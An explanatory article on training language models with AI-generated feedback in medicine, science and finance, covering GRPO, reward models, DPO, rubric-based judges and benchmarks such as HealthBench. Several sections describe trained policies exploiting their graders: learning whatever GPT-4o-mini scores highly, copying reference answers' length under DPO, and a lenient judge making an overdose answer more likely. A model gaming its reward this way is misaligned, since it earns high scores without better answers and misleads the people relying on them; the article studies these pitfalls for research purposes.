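# AI-generated feedback as a reward for training language models in expert fields

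## What AI feedback is and why expert fields use it

AI feedback is one AI model's judgment of another's output, used as a training signal. A developer who wants a language model to give better medical advice can have it write several answers to a question, have a second model grade them, and adjust the first model to make answers like the highly graded ones more likely. This is usually called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), after reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves through trial and reward. It appeals most in fields such as medicine, law, finance and science, where programs can check few of the answers and the people qualified to check them are scarce and expensive.

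### How a reward changes a model

A language model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token and draws one, so asking it the same question several times produces different answers. Reinforcement learning depends on that variety. The model being trained, called the policy, writes several answers, and a person, a program or another model gives each one a number, the reward. An update then raises the probability of the tokens in high-reward answers and lowers it for those in low-reward answers. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, point out that a reward given only after the last token is a single number for the whole answer and doesn't show which sentence led to it.

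Much of the work in expert fields uses an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a mathematical language model, introduced. An earlier algorithm, PPO, needs a second network of about the policy's own size to estimate how well an answer ought to do. GRPO does without it and takes the average reward of several answers to the same question as the yardstick. For answer *i* with reward *r<sub>i</sub>*, the quantity that drives the update is the advantage:

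$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Take four answers with rewards of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation about 0.224, so the advantages come to +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Training makes the first two answers more likely and the last two less, the outer two most strongly. (These figures divide the summed squared deviations by four. Software that divides by three gives ±1.16 and ±0.39, a dependence on convention that *OR Else* (2026), a paper on a variant of the algorithm, also notes.)

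Only an answer's reward relative to the others in its group matters here. Adding 0.1 to all four rewards leaves the advantages unchanged, so a grader that overscores every answer equally does no harm, but one that puts two answers in the wrong order pushes the policy the wrong way. When all the answers get the same reward, the policy learns nothing from them. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, calculate how often this happens with a pass-or-fail reward. If the policy succeeds with probability *p* and the group has *G* answers, the chance that all the rewards match is *p<sup>G</sup>* + (1 − *p*)*<sup>G</sup>*. For a hard question with a 10% success rate and groups of eight, that is 43%. In their training runs, rewards differed within only 6.5% of groups under a binary reward, compared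 with 44% under a graded one. Partial credit therefore gives the algorithm more groups to learn from, whether or not it describes the answers better.

GRPO also caps the effect of any single update and penalizes the policy for drifting too far from a reference copy of itself. Even with these limits, accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 46.8% to 51.7% in *DeepSeekMath*. Training made the majority answer among many samples correct more often, but it did not raise the chance that at least one sample was correct. This suggests that reward makes a model produce more reliably what it could already produce some of the time. If the same holds in medicine, this training will not teach a model a fact that never appears in its sampled answers, however good the grader is.

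### Where the reward comes from

Rewards come from people, rules or AI models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. They can't do this for every answer during training, so developers train a separate network, called a reward model, to score answers by predicting which ones people would prefer. They then train the language model on those scores. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) reports that RLHF typically takes tens of thousands of human labels.

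A rule-based reward needs no such labels. A program compares the final answer with a known one, or runs the submitted code against tests, and returns 1 or 0. This is called a verifiable reward, and it accounts for much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming.

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model judges the outputs instead of a person. Its choices between answers can be used to train a reward model, or its grades can serve directly as the reward. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives three motives for using AI feedback: the cost of human labels, the growing agreement between models' and people's judgments, and the possibility that people may struggle to assess systems that outperform them. However, Pan and colleagues cite evidence that models favour their own writing and that the order of two answers can affect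 their judgments.

Rules would be the obvious source of reward in expert fields if they could score more of the work. A program can mark a multiple-choice medical exam, and *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) mentions earlier work that trained a small model on such questions. But patients ask open-ended questions, and a useful reply may have to get the diagnosis right, mention the dangerous alternative, ask about other medicines and stay readable.

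The sciences have the same trouble even where a fact is not in dispute. One item in the science training set that Gunjal and colleagues built asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or in benzene, and asks for the reasoning. The reference answer, the one taken as correct, is a single sentence in favour of ethanol. A rule could check that much. It could not check whether the reply explains polarity properly or wrongly treats a covalent acid as an ionic compound, and both points are among the seven criteria for the reward. (The question also refers to "immulcifiers", apparently a garbling of emulsifiers. The model that wrote the criteria kept the word and made it one of them, which a chemist would probably not have done.)

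In finance, Bansal and colleagues at the investment firm Vanguard consider a system that rewrites a user's query so that a search finds the right documents. The quality of a rewrite is a matter of degree and depends on regulatory nuance and the institution's own vocabulary. They had experts grade roughly 100 examples and explain their grades, then turned the explanations into instructions for an AI grader. The reported training used Natural Questions, a general question-answering dataset, so it tests the method but doesn't show how well it works on financial documents. This literature discusses law less. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) names legal statutes and financial guidelines as possible sources of grading criteria, but someone must still decide whether an argument meets those standards.

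Experts' own answers do not settle the matter either. In *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li et al., 2026), a Chinese medical benchmark with 30 physician-defined criteria per case, hospital physicians answered 285 of the cases and other physicians graded the answers. On average, the answers met 10.2 of the 30 criteria, or 34%. Brevity probably explains a good part of this, since a working doctor does not write out thirty points, so the figure is weak evidence of disagreement. But it does mean that a physician's answer cannot be assumed complete, and that someone has to decide which omissions matter.

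Expert fields also use AI feedback because training requires so many judgments. The medical training set in *Rubrics as Rewards* has about 20,000 questions with an average of 7.5 criteria each, and the policy writes 16 answers per question. If each criterion were judged separately, a single pass through the data would take about 2.4 million yes-or-no decisions, more than any hospital could spare the staff to make.

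### From human labels to rubrics

In 2017, before chatbots made reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) famous, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used it to train agents to play Atari games. They showed people pairs of short clips and asked which looked better. OpenAI later applied the method to text summaries and then to InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT.

RLAIF began with *Constitutional AI*, in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic tried to train a harmless assistant using 16 short written principles instead of human labels for harm. First, a model that already followed instructions criticized and rewrote its own harmful replies using a randomly drawn principle, and the researchers trained a fresh model on the rewrites. That new model then wrote two replies to each of a large set of provocative prompts. Another language model was given the conversation, both replies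 and one principle, and was asked to pick the less harmful reply. Its probabilities for the two options became the label.

This produced 182,831 comparisons on harmlessness. The researchers combined them with 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness, trained one reward model on all of them, and used it to train the policy. The first RLAIF system therefore still relied on people to judge helpfulness. Crowdworkers found the new models less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human labels for both qualities. Models that were trained too much began to add stock reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most of their replies to hostile prompts.

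In this result, the AI replaced crowdworkers' labels on a matter that an ordinary adult can judge competently. Bai and colleagues had first checked their models on 438 comparisons, mostly about harm and evasiveness, and found that large models reasoning step by step came close to reward models trained on human preferences. Neither the result nor the check shows that a model can judge matters that require expertise, such as whether a dose is safe.

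Chen and colleagues describe how the success of verifiable rewards in mathematics and code exposed the lack of anything similar for open-ended tasks. Researchers then turned to rubrics, lists of explicit criteria that had mainly been used to evaluate finished models. From 2025, in work such as *Rubrics as Rewards*, an AI judge produced the reward by checking each answer against a rubric specific to that question.

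### HealthBench

HealthBench, which Arora and colleagues at OpenAI published in May 2025, is the most important benchmark for this line of research. It consists of 5,000 health conversations, each ending with a message that the model under test must answer. *Dissecting HealthBench* (Liu and Liu, 2025), an independent analysis, counts 48,562 grading criteria, written by 262 physicians with experience across 60 countries. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks that includes HealthBench, lists 26 specialties and seven themes for it. *Medmarks* also lists two subsets whose results are often reported separately: HealthBench Consensus, with 3,671 examples and 34 criteria that several physicians validated, and HealthBench Hard, with 1,000 examples chosen for difficulty.

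Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for things an answer should not do. A model of the GPT-4 family decides for each criterion whether the answer meets it. The score for a conversation is the points earned divided by the total positive points available, and it can be negative. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), which follows the official protocol, averages these scores with equal weight for each conversation and clips the average to between 0 and 100%. Physicians contribute only the criteria, so the grading of each answer is already AI feedback.

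Liu and Liu found that the conditions in HealthBench reflect what the public asks about more than what clinicians see. Most of the conversations are synthetic, 85% are in English, and rare diseases make up under 5% of disease mentions. Most exchanges are short, so the benchmark has little bearing on care that lasts months or involves several departments.

Gunjal and colleagues report that training with rubric-based rewards gave a relative gain of up to 31% on HealthBench over training with a judge that gives an overall score without a rubric. However, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, both supplied the rewards during training and graded the HealthBench answers afterwards. Some of the gain could therefore come from learning to write answers that GPT-4o-mini tends to score highly, and the HealthBench score alone cannot distinguish this from an improvement in the medical content.

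### One question, from sampled answer to update

A question from the medical training set of Gunjal and colleagues shows where experts stop being involved. A 50-year-old man weighing 65 kg has severe metabolic acidosis, with a blood pH of 7.05 and a base deficit of 40 mEq/L. How much sodium bicarbonate should he receive in the first four hours? In the reference answer, his total deficit is 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 mEq, but the recommended dose for that period is only about 150 mEq because rapid correction is dangerous.

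The first stand-in may already have been used for the reference answer, since reference answers in this research come from experts or from stronger language models. The second certainly was, because GPT-4o turned the reference answer into a rubric of seven criteria and labelled each one by importance. The two essential criteria are applying the formula and recommending about 150 mEq. The three important ones are explaining why the correction is partial, showing the calculation before noting the reduced dose, and using the patient's data accurately. The optional one is reading the deficit as a sign of severe acidosis that calls for caution. The last criterion covers a pitfall, failing to warn about overcorrection. The researchers give a weight of 1.0 to each essential criterion, 0.7 to each important one, 0.3 to the optional one and 0.9 to avoiding the pitfall, for a total of 5.3.

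Suppose the policy writes four answers (the experiments used 16). GPT-4o-mini, the third stand-in, marks which criteria each answer meets. An answer's reward is the total weight of the criteria it meets, divided by 5.3. This example adds up the weights because that is easier to follow, but in the experiments it worked somewhat better to have the judge read the rubric and give one overall mark. The table scores these invented answers twice, once with a strict judge and once with a lenient one.

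| Answer | Reward, strict judge | Advantage | Reward, lenient judge | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 mEq, with calculation, reasons and warning | 0.94 | +1.48 | 0.94 | +1.37 |
| 150 mEq, with reasons and warning but no calculation | 0.49 | +0.15 | 0.49 | +0.01 |
| 780 mEq, with calculation and patient data, no warning | 0.32 | −0.35 | 0.51 | +0.07 |
| 780 mEq, with no explanation | 0.00 | −1.29 | 0.00 | −1.46 |

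The two judges differ only on the third answer, which meets only the first half of two criteria. It shows the calculation but doesn't reduce the dose, and it describes the acidosis as severe but doesn't advise caution. The strict judge gives no credit for either criterion, while the lenient judge gives credit for both, which raises the reward from 0.32 to 0.51. The third answer, with its full 780 mEq dose, then scores higher than the terse but safe answer. Its advantage also becomes positive, so the update makes the overdose slightly more likely.

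## Training a reward model on AI-generated preferences

Grading against a rubric requires someone to write criteria for every question. The older form of AI feedback, used in *Constitutional AI*, avoids this work by having a model pick the better of two answers to the same question and training a reward model on thousands of such choices. The labelling model can be large and slow because it finishes labelling before the policy's training begins. The reward model, which has to score every answer the policy writes, can be much smaller.

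### Labelling a pair

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) describes a prompt that gives the labelling model instructions, a text and two candidate responses numbered 1 and 2, then asks which response it prefers. As in *Constitutional AI*, the label comes from the model's probabilities for the two options, so it records how strong the preference was. The researchers rescale the probabilities of the tokens "1" and "2" to add up to one, so 0.72 and 0.08 become 0.9 and 0.1. They can also ask the model to explain its view and add the explanation to the prompt before they take the probabilities. In their tests, this consistently brought the labels closer to people's choices.

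Position bias, the effect of answer order on the choice, was strongest in the smaller labelling models that Lee and colleagues tried. To correct for it, they label every pair twice, reversing the order the second time, and average the results. Suppose answer A gets 0.9 when it comes first and 0.6 when it comes second. The average, 0.75, is a soft label that favours A without treating it as certainly better. A model that has no preference between the answers, but gives 0.8 to whichever comes first, would give A 0.8 and then 0.2. These average to 0.5, which favours neither answer.

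Swapping the order of the two answers doubles the number of calls to the labelling model and only helps with position bias. Any preference the model has for long answers, or for answers that sound like its own, will affect the labels in either order.

### Turning labels into scores

A reward model is usually a language model with an added output layer that produces one number for a whole answer. Training needs a rule that connects two such numbers with a preference, and nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons that dates from 1952. For scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted probability that A is better is

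$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give 0.5, and the probability approaches 1 as A's lead grows. If *p* is the label, the loss that training tries to reduce is

$$L = -\left[\,p \log \sigma(r_A - r_B) + (1-p)\log\left(1 - \sigma(r_A - r_B)\right)\right]$$

With a hard label, *p* = 1, only the first term remains.

Suppose the reward model currently gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4. The difference of 0.8 corresponds to a predicted preference of 0.69 for A. With a soft label of 0.75, the loss is −(0.75 × log 0.69 + 0.25 × log 0.31), or about 0.57. Training will widen the gap to about 1.10, where the prediction matches the label and the loss reaches its minimum of 0.56. A hard label of 1 would push the scores apart about five times as strongly, because the push is proportional to the label minus the prediction, which is 0.31 for the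 hard label and 0.06 for the soft one. It would also keep pushing however wide the gap became, so the predicted preference for A would end up above the labelling model's 0.75.

The reward model's loss depends only on the difference between two answers' scores, so adding 5 to the score of every answer to a question does not change the loss. A score of 1.2 therefore means only that the model ranks the answer above a lower-scoring answer to the same question, and both may recommend a harmful dose. The arbitrary offset does not harm GRPO training, because GRPO also compares answers only within a question, but such a score is unsuitable as a safety threshold.

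### Training the policy, with or without a reward model

The reward model learns from answers by the original policy. As reinforcement learning changes the policy, its answers become less like those examples, and the reward model's scores become less reliable. Lee and colleagues call such a reward model stale. Developers can collect new labels and retrain it at intervals, which takes time, or drop it and have the labelling model score each answer directly.

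Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids the separate reward model in another way. It trains the policy on the preference pairs themselves. The loss is the Bradley-Terry loss again, but the score of an answer is now a measure of how much more likely the policy has become to write it:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

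Here *x* is the question, *y* the answer, $\pi_\theta$ the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a frozen copy of the policy from before training. The constant *β* sets how far the policy must move from that copy to fit a preference label. At the start the two are identical, so every score is zero and every predicted preference is 0.5. With *β* at 0.1, a common setting, a predicted preference of 0.69 requires the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one to grow by a factor of about 3,000. Small changes to each token's probability can produce a factor this large, because an answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of hundreds of tokens.

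DPO takes less compute and is more stable than reinforcement learning because the policy doesn't have to generate text during training. For the same reason, basic DPO learns only from answers collected beforehand, so its results depend heavily on where those answers came from.

### Where the two answers come from

The simplest way to get a pair of answers to compare is to sample both from the policy, as Bai and colleagues did for harmlessness. The answers then differ in ways that actually occur in the policy's output. But on a hard medical question both may be wrong, and the AI labeller can only pick the less wrong one.

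Another method pairs a stronger model's answer with the policy's own. Ghassabi, Baradaran Kashani and colleagues (2026), in *Gaokerena*, used it to train Gaokerena-R, a small medical model for Persian, a language with few medical datasets. They started from Aya-Expanse-8B, a multilingual model, and gave it multiple-choice medical questions. When it chose wrongly, its reasoning became the rejected answer. They then gave the correct option to a larger reasoning model from DeepSeek, which wrote an explanation leading to that option. This explanation became the preferred answer. In a second procedure, the larger model only pointed out the conceptual error, and the small model tried again. If it succeeded, its corrected answer became the preferred one. This seldom worked, yielding about one pair for every 19 from the first procedure. The researchers trained the model with DPO on about 11,000 pairs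 in all.

The AI feedback here is unusual because the answer key determines which answer is better, while the larger model supplies the explanation or criticism. The key can be used to check the conclusion but not the reasoning, because a model that already has the right answer can reach it by a bad argument.

Gaokerena-R scored 52.98% on a Persian translation of about 1,000 medical exam questions, compared with 46.64% for Aya-Expanse-8B, the model it was trained from. However, the two were tested under different conditions. Gaokerena-R reasoned step by step and answered each question five times, and an option needed at least three votes to be selected. If no option had three votes, Aya-Expanse-8B made the final choice. For its own score, Aya-Expanse-8B answered each question once, without reasoning. When Gaokerena-R also answered directly, it scored 46.28%, slightly below Aya-Expanse-8B.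 The gain therefore appears only with the extra reasoning and voting, and comparing the two main scores can't separate their effect from that of the preference training. Ghassabi and colleagues do report that Gaokerena-R was more likely than Aya-Expanse-8B to include a correct answer among its first one, two or three samples, which is some evidence that the training helped.

Training on preferences does not seem to have made Gaokerena-R more factually reliable. A sister model, Gaokerena-V, was trained on Persian medical text instead. When both models answered the same 1,600 questions, another DeepSeek model judged 18.0% of Gaokerena-R's claims to be false, compared with 17.7% of Gaokerena-V's.

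### When the preferred answer differs in style

Many medical datasets already contain answers by doctors. Using the doctor's text as the preferred answer and a model's text as the rejected one creates preference pairs without any extra labeling. But the two texts also differ in length, structure and phrasing, and neither DPO nor a reward model can determine which difference is the reason for the preference.

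*Analyzing and Improving Fine-Grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (Mohammadizadehsamakosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) studies this in models that answer questions about medical images. For example, a chest X-ray shows an opacity in the left lung. The reference answer is short and says "left", while the model's answer is a long paragraph that says "right". DPO adds up the changes in probability over all the words of each answer. The model can therefore satisfy the label by changing that one word, which helps only on this pair, or by learning to write short answers, which helps on nearly every pair in the dataset.

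In their experiments, DPO with reference answers as the preferred ones taught the model to copy the references' length. The model also got better at ranking the preferred answers above the rejected ones, an apparent sign of successful training, but its accuracy on open-ended questions from SLAKE, a set of questions about medical images, rose only from 47.5% to 47.8%.

The researchers then built pairs by editing the model's own answers. If an answer was wrong, they replaced only the erroneous words and preferred the corrected version. If it was right, they introduced a plausible medical error into a copy and preferred the original. Both answers in a pair now had the same style, and accuracy on the same questions rose to 55.4%. On a second dataset, VQA-RAD, the edited pairs did little better than the mismatched ones, at 58.1% against 57.4% overall. Putting both answers into the short reference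 format worked best there, at 61.2%. The results are good evidence for matching the style of the two answers and weaker evidence for any particular style. All of them come from radiology, and GPT-4o-mini judged the answers.

One of the paper's examples shows that training can change the style of an answer without preserving its accuracy. When asked whether the angles between the diaphragm and the ribs were preserved on an X-ray, the original model correctly said yes and explained what that meant, but after DPO it incorrectly answered "No".

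Bhujel (2026), in *PrivMedChat*, builds text pairs in a similar way. The project's main aim is privacy: it adds noise during training so that no single patient's conversation leaves much trace in the model. For its preference data, it takes a physician's reply from a collection of online consultations as the preferred answer. A general-purpose model, told to act as a non-expert and to avoid detailed diagnosis, writes the rejected one. Filters remove refusals, repetitive text, replies under ten words and pairs in which the two answers are nearly the same in meaning. This leaves between 10,000 and 50,000 pairs. (The paper's summary of its algorithm describes a different method, in which a language model scores several candidates, but the detailed account is of physician against non-expert.)

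Bhujel caps the length of the generated replies, which removes one obvious cue. But doctors on a consultation website still write differently from chatbots, and a reward model could use such differences to separate the two without any medical knowledge. The physician's reply also isn't always the better one, since doctors' answers can leave out a good deal, as they did in ClinConsensus.

The finished model scored highest in a comparison judged by three other language models, with 2.86 overall against 2.48 for a version without the preference stage. The gain may reflect better medical advice or a more agreeable manner, and it is unclear which from the score alone. An automatic check of 500 replies per model was also inconclusive. Averaged over the four privacy settings that Bhujel tried, hallucinations fell from 2.3% to 1.9% with the preference stage, while harmful advice rose from 0.25% to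 0.5%, a difference of one or two replies in 500.

### What a reward model's accuracy measures

Developers usually test a reward model on preference pairs held out of its training, but an example from psychological counselling shows that such a test can miss a lot. In *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills*, Zhang, Eack and Chen (2025) collected 26,483 messages in which clients describe their problems. For each message, four models drawn from a pool of 20 replied as therapists would. GPT-4o rated every reply from 1 to 5 on seven principles, including empathy, clarity, avoiding harm and encouraging clients to explore their own feelings. Computer scientists had developed the principles with experts in social work and psychiatry. The researchers averaged the seven ratings and kept pairs of replies whose averages differed by at least one point. The dataset, PsyCoPref, has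 34,329 pairs for training and 2,324 for testing.

Two professional psychotherapists checked 200 of the pairs. They agreed with each other on 174. One agreed with the dataset's labels on 184 and the other on 170, an average of 88.5%. GPT-4o's labels therefore matched the therapists' judgments on these pairs about as often as the therapists agreed with each other. Most AI-labelled datasets in expert fields have weaker evidence that their labels match expert judgment.

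The two reward models trained on PsyCoPref picked the labelled winner in 98.1% and 97.8% of the test pairs, while the best general-purpose reward model scored 87.3%. But GPT-4o also labelled the test set, so these figures measure how well the reward models reproduce GPT-4o's preferences on new messages. If the 200 checked pairs are typical, a reward model that matches 98% of the labels agrees with a therapist on only 86.5% to 90.5% of pairs.

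The test also leaves out the hard cases. It compares only the best and worst of the four replies to each message, and it drops the message if those two are less than a point apart, which removed 29% of the held-out messages. During training, a policy's answers to the same question are often very similar, and the reward model still has to rank them. Its 98% score on clear differences is weak evidence of how well it will rank similar answers.

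A reward model's accuracy may also come partly from recognizing individual models' writing styles, since some of the 20 models won far more often than others.

The evidence is stronger for the policies that Zhang and colleagues then trained. The best, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, was trained with repeated rounds of DPO. In each round it generated eight replies per message, and the replies that the reward model scored highest and lowest formed a new pair. With GPT-4o as the judge, this model's replies beat GPT-4o's own in 87.0% of cases, up from 29.3% before training. A single run of DPO on the original fixed pairs reached 72.9%.

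Length accounts for part of this. When the researchers asked for replies about as long as GPT-4o's, the figures fell to 77.0% for the repeated rounds and 49.3% for the fixed pairs. The psychotherapists then compared 200 pairs of replies and also preferred the trained model overall. Their choices matched GPT-4o's 82.5% of the time, so the improvement does not just reflect GPT-4o's preferences.

The trained model still does better when judged by the seven principles. In one example, a client reports growing paranoia, fearing that people are poisoning them and that relatives will kill them. The paper praises the trained model's reply for its detailed empathy and its invitation to explore the fears together. Neither that reply nor GPT-4o's suggests a psychiatric assessment, and none of the principles covers when to refer a client elsewhere. Anything the criteria leave out will also be missing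 from the labels and the reward model.

Some developers train reward models on a mix of AI and human preferences. Google's AMIE is a research system that talks with patients by text and plans their care over several visits. Palepu, Liévin and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management*, trained its reward model on preferences from people and a language model about conversational replies and case management recommendations. They used the reward model to refine the part of AMIE that talks to the patient, which builds on Gemini 1.5 Flash.

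In a blinded trial with patient actors and 100 invented cases, specialist physicians judged AMIE's management reasoning to be no worse than that of 21 primary care doctors, and its treatments to be more precise. This is the most impressive clinical result for any system in this section, but AMIE's care plans come from a second component that searches 627 clinical guideline documents, drafts four plans and merges them. The trial tested everything together, so it doesn't show what the AI-generated preferences contributed.

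### Choosing pairs and getting more from the labelling model

Many comparisons teach a reward model very little because it could already predict the result. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) try to pick the useful ones before they are labeled. For each question, 30 models write answers. A group of small reward models scores the answers, and the spread of the scores shows how uncertain the estimate is. The system then chooses one pair of answers, a large language model labels it, and the reward models train on the new label before the next batch.

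One of their two new selection rules picks the pair of answers with the largest plausible gap in quality. Suppose the reward models' estimates are 1.2 ± 0.3 for answer A, 0.4 ± 0.1 for B and 0.5 ± 0.6 for C. The central estimates for A and B are furthest apart. But A could be as high as 1.5 and C as low as −0.1, a gap of 1.6, while the widest plausible gap between A and B is 1.2. The rule therefore sends A and C for labelling. It favours pairs that probably differ a lot in quality and answers whose estimates are still uncertain.

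Melikidze and colleagues report results as good as or better than those of earlier methods with as little as a sixth of the labelled data. Their benchmarks cover general abilities such as school mathematics and following instructions, so the saving may not carry over to medicine or law. If it did, it would matter more in those fields when experts such as cardiologists do the labelling. Labels from a language model are already cheap, and the method still has to generate 30 answers per question to choose two.

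The labelling model can also improve answers as well as choose between them. In *RM-Distiller* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026), it first rewrites the rejected answer, changing as little as possible while bringing it up to the standard of the labelling model's own answer. In one example, the question is how to get the last element of a list in Python. The rejected answer gives `L[0]`, which is the first element, and the rewrite changes only that, to `L[-1]`. Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues used the same remedy for differences in style in their work on medical images.

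The labelling model then scores both versions, and the reward model learns to reproduce the size of the difference between them:

$$L_{\text{margin}} = \left[(r_w - r_l) - (s_w - s_l)\right]^2$$

Here *r* is the reward model's score, *s* is the labelling model's score, and the subscripts mark the preferred and rejected answers. The gap between the reward model's two scores should thus be small for a trivial improvement and large for a serious correction. Ordinary hard labels can't express this difference, which is useful when an answer involves something like a drug dose. The reward model also continues to train on ordinary text prediction, using the labelling model's answers, so that it keeps its language ability while learning to score.

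With GPT-4o as the labelling model and 10,000 training examples, this raised a small reward model's average on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, from 70.3% to 79.5%. On a second test, RM-Bench, its accuracy rose from 13.6% to 32.2% on the hard pairs but fell from 91.9% to 86.4% on the easy ones. The improved model still does worse on the hard pairs than random guessing, which would get half of them right, probably because it favours the wrong answer for the way it is presented. The changes in accuracy suggest that the new model relies on presentation less than before, but still far too much.

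Zhou and colleagues worked with general questions, where GPT-4o usually edits answers competently. Minimal edits are particularly risky in expert fields. If the labelling model mistakenly corrects a safe dose to a dangerous one and leaves the rest of the answer unchanged, that error is the only difference between the two texts, so it is all the reward model can learn from the pair.

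## Scoring answers with an AI judge and a rubric

A reward model must be trained on thousands of labelled pairs, and it gives only scores, without reasons. Developers can skip that training by having a language model grade each of the policy's answers directly during training of the policy. This judge needs only instructions, so its grades depend a good deal on them.

### Four ways to ask for a grade

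Gunjal and colleagues tested the main scoring methods with the same policy and judge. In the simplest, the judge receives the question and one answer and rates the answer's overall quality from 1 to 10. The researchers rescale the rating to between 0 and 1 and use it as the reward. They tell the judge that it is an expert evaluator, but the only standard they give it is a scale from "very poor" to "excellent". If the question is about a drug dose, the judge has to rely on its training to tell whether the dose is right.

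The second option adds a reference answer, and the judge rates the policy's answer against it. The reference supplies the facts, but the judge still has to decide which parts of it matter. A good answer may score lower because it takes a different approach from the reference.

A rubric specifies beforehand what matters in an answer. In the third option, the judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and a formula combines the results. In the fourth, the judge receives the whole rubric, with each criterion labelled by importance, and gives a single rating from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues call the third option explicit aggregation and the fourth implicit aggregation. The prompt for the single rating leaves out the reference answer, so the judge sees only the facts from it that the criteria repeat.

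Chen and colleagues describe these differences with terms from educational testing. Holistic grading gives a single overall judgment, and atomic grading uses yes-or-no checks. Analytic grading falls between the two and scores several qualities separately, as GPT-4o did with the seven principles for counselling replies.

Rubrics are useful with a small judge model because a criterion can state expert knowledge that the judge may lack. Gunjal and colleagues tell the model that writes the rubrics to make every criterion clear to non-experts. One of their example criteria is that the answer identifies a non-contrast helical CT scan as the most sensitive test for stones in the ureter. A judge can check this by reading the answer, even if it could not have named the scan. But if the criterion names the wrong scan, the judge will reward every answer that names it too.

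### The weighted sum

When the judge checks criteria separately, the reward for an answer $\hat{y}$ to a question $x$ is

$$r(x, \hat{y}) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j \, c_j(x, \hat{y})}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

$k$ is the number of criteria, $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the judge finds that the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if not. A verifiable reward is the special case with one criterion that a program can check.

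For an invented example, take someone on warfarin, a blood thinner, who asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. The rubric has one criterion of each kind, with the weights from *Rubrics as Rewards*:

- Essential, 1.0: advises against ibuprofen because of the risk of bleeding.
- Important, 0.7: names a safer painkiller.
- Optional, 0.3: explains that ibuprofen can irritate the stomach.
- Pitfall, 0.9: avoids telling the person to stop taking warfarin.

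The weights add up to 2.9. A reply that does everything except name a safer painkiller gets 2.2 points, so its reward is 2.2/2.9 = 0.76. If the reply also says "ask your pharmacist about other options" and the judge wrongly counts that as naming a safer painkiller, the reward rises to 1.0, the same as for a complete reply. Under GRPO the two replies then have the same advantage, so training does not favour naming the painkiller.

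| What the reply gets wrong or leaves out | Points | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.9 | 1.00 |
| Optional criterion | 2.6 | 0.90 |
| Important criterion | 2.2 | 0.76 |
| Pitfall (advises stopping warfarin) | 2.0 | 0.69 |
| Essential criterion | 1.9 | 0.66 |
| Important and optional criteria | 1.9 | 0.66 |

The last two rows show a weakness of adding up points. A reply that calls ibuprofen perfectly safe but meets the other three criteria gets the same score as one that correctly warns against it but leaves out the alternative and the explanation. The instructions for writing rubrics define an essential criterion as one without which the answer is invalid. A weighted sum can't express that, because a reply that misses an essential criterion only loses more points than it would for missing another.

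GRPO compares answers only within a group of answers to the same question. The formula's denominator is the same for all of them, so it cancels out. Adding 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall has the same effect as subtracting 0.9 for falling into it, because the two versions differ by a constant. A criterion affects the advantages, and therefore what the policy learns, only if some answers in the group meet it and others don't.

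The wording of a pitfall matters. Gunjal and colleagues state that they phrase pitfalls positively, so that meeting the criterion is good. Yet in their instructions they ask for pitfalls that begin "Does not mention" or "Recommends", and the pitfall in the bicarbonate rubric reads "Does not mention the risks" of rapid overcorrection. A judge that took this literally would credit an answer for omitting the warning.

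With the single rating, nobody has to choose weights, and the judge can in principle let a dangerous error decide the rating. But the rating doesn't show which criteria the judge thought the answer had met. It is also coarse, since with 16 answers and only ten possible ratings, some answers must tie.

### Results in medicine and science

Gunjal and colleagues built a training set of 20,625 science questions in addition to their roughly 20,000 medical questions, half of which are about diagnosis. The science questions are mostly chemistry and physics, with some biology, and o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, wrote their rubrics. The instructions for both sets were to write 7 to 20 criteria, depending on the question's complexity. The average is 7.5, so most rubrics must be close to the minimum.

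The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, an openly available model with 7 billion parameters, and GPT-4o-mini was the judge. Training took 300 steps on one machine with eight graphics processors. Besides the overall grade and the grade against a reference answer, the researchers tried using the same four generic criteria for every question: correctness, completeness, concision and usefulness. They also tested the model before this training and the version its developers had tuned to follow instructions.

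The rubric with a single rating did best overall. It produced the 31% gain on HealthBench and beat the overall grade by a relative 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. It only slightly outperformed the grade against a reference answer. The generic list unsurprisingly did poorly, because a criterion that only requires the answer to be correct doesn't help a judge that can't identify the right dose.

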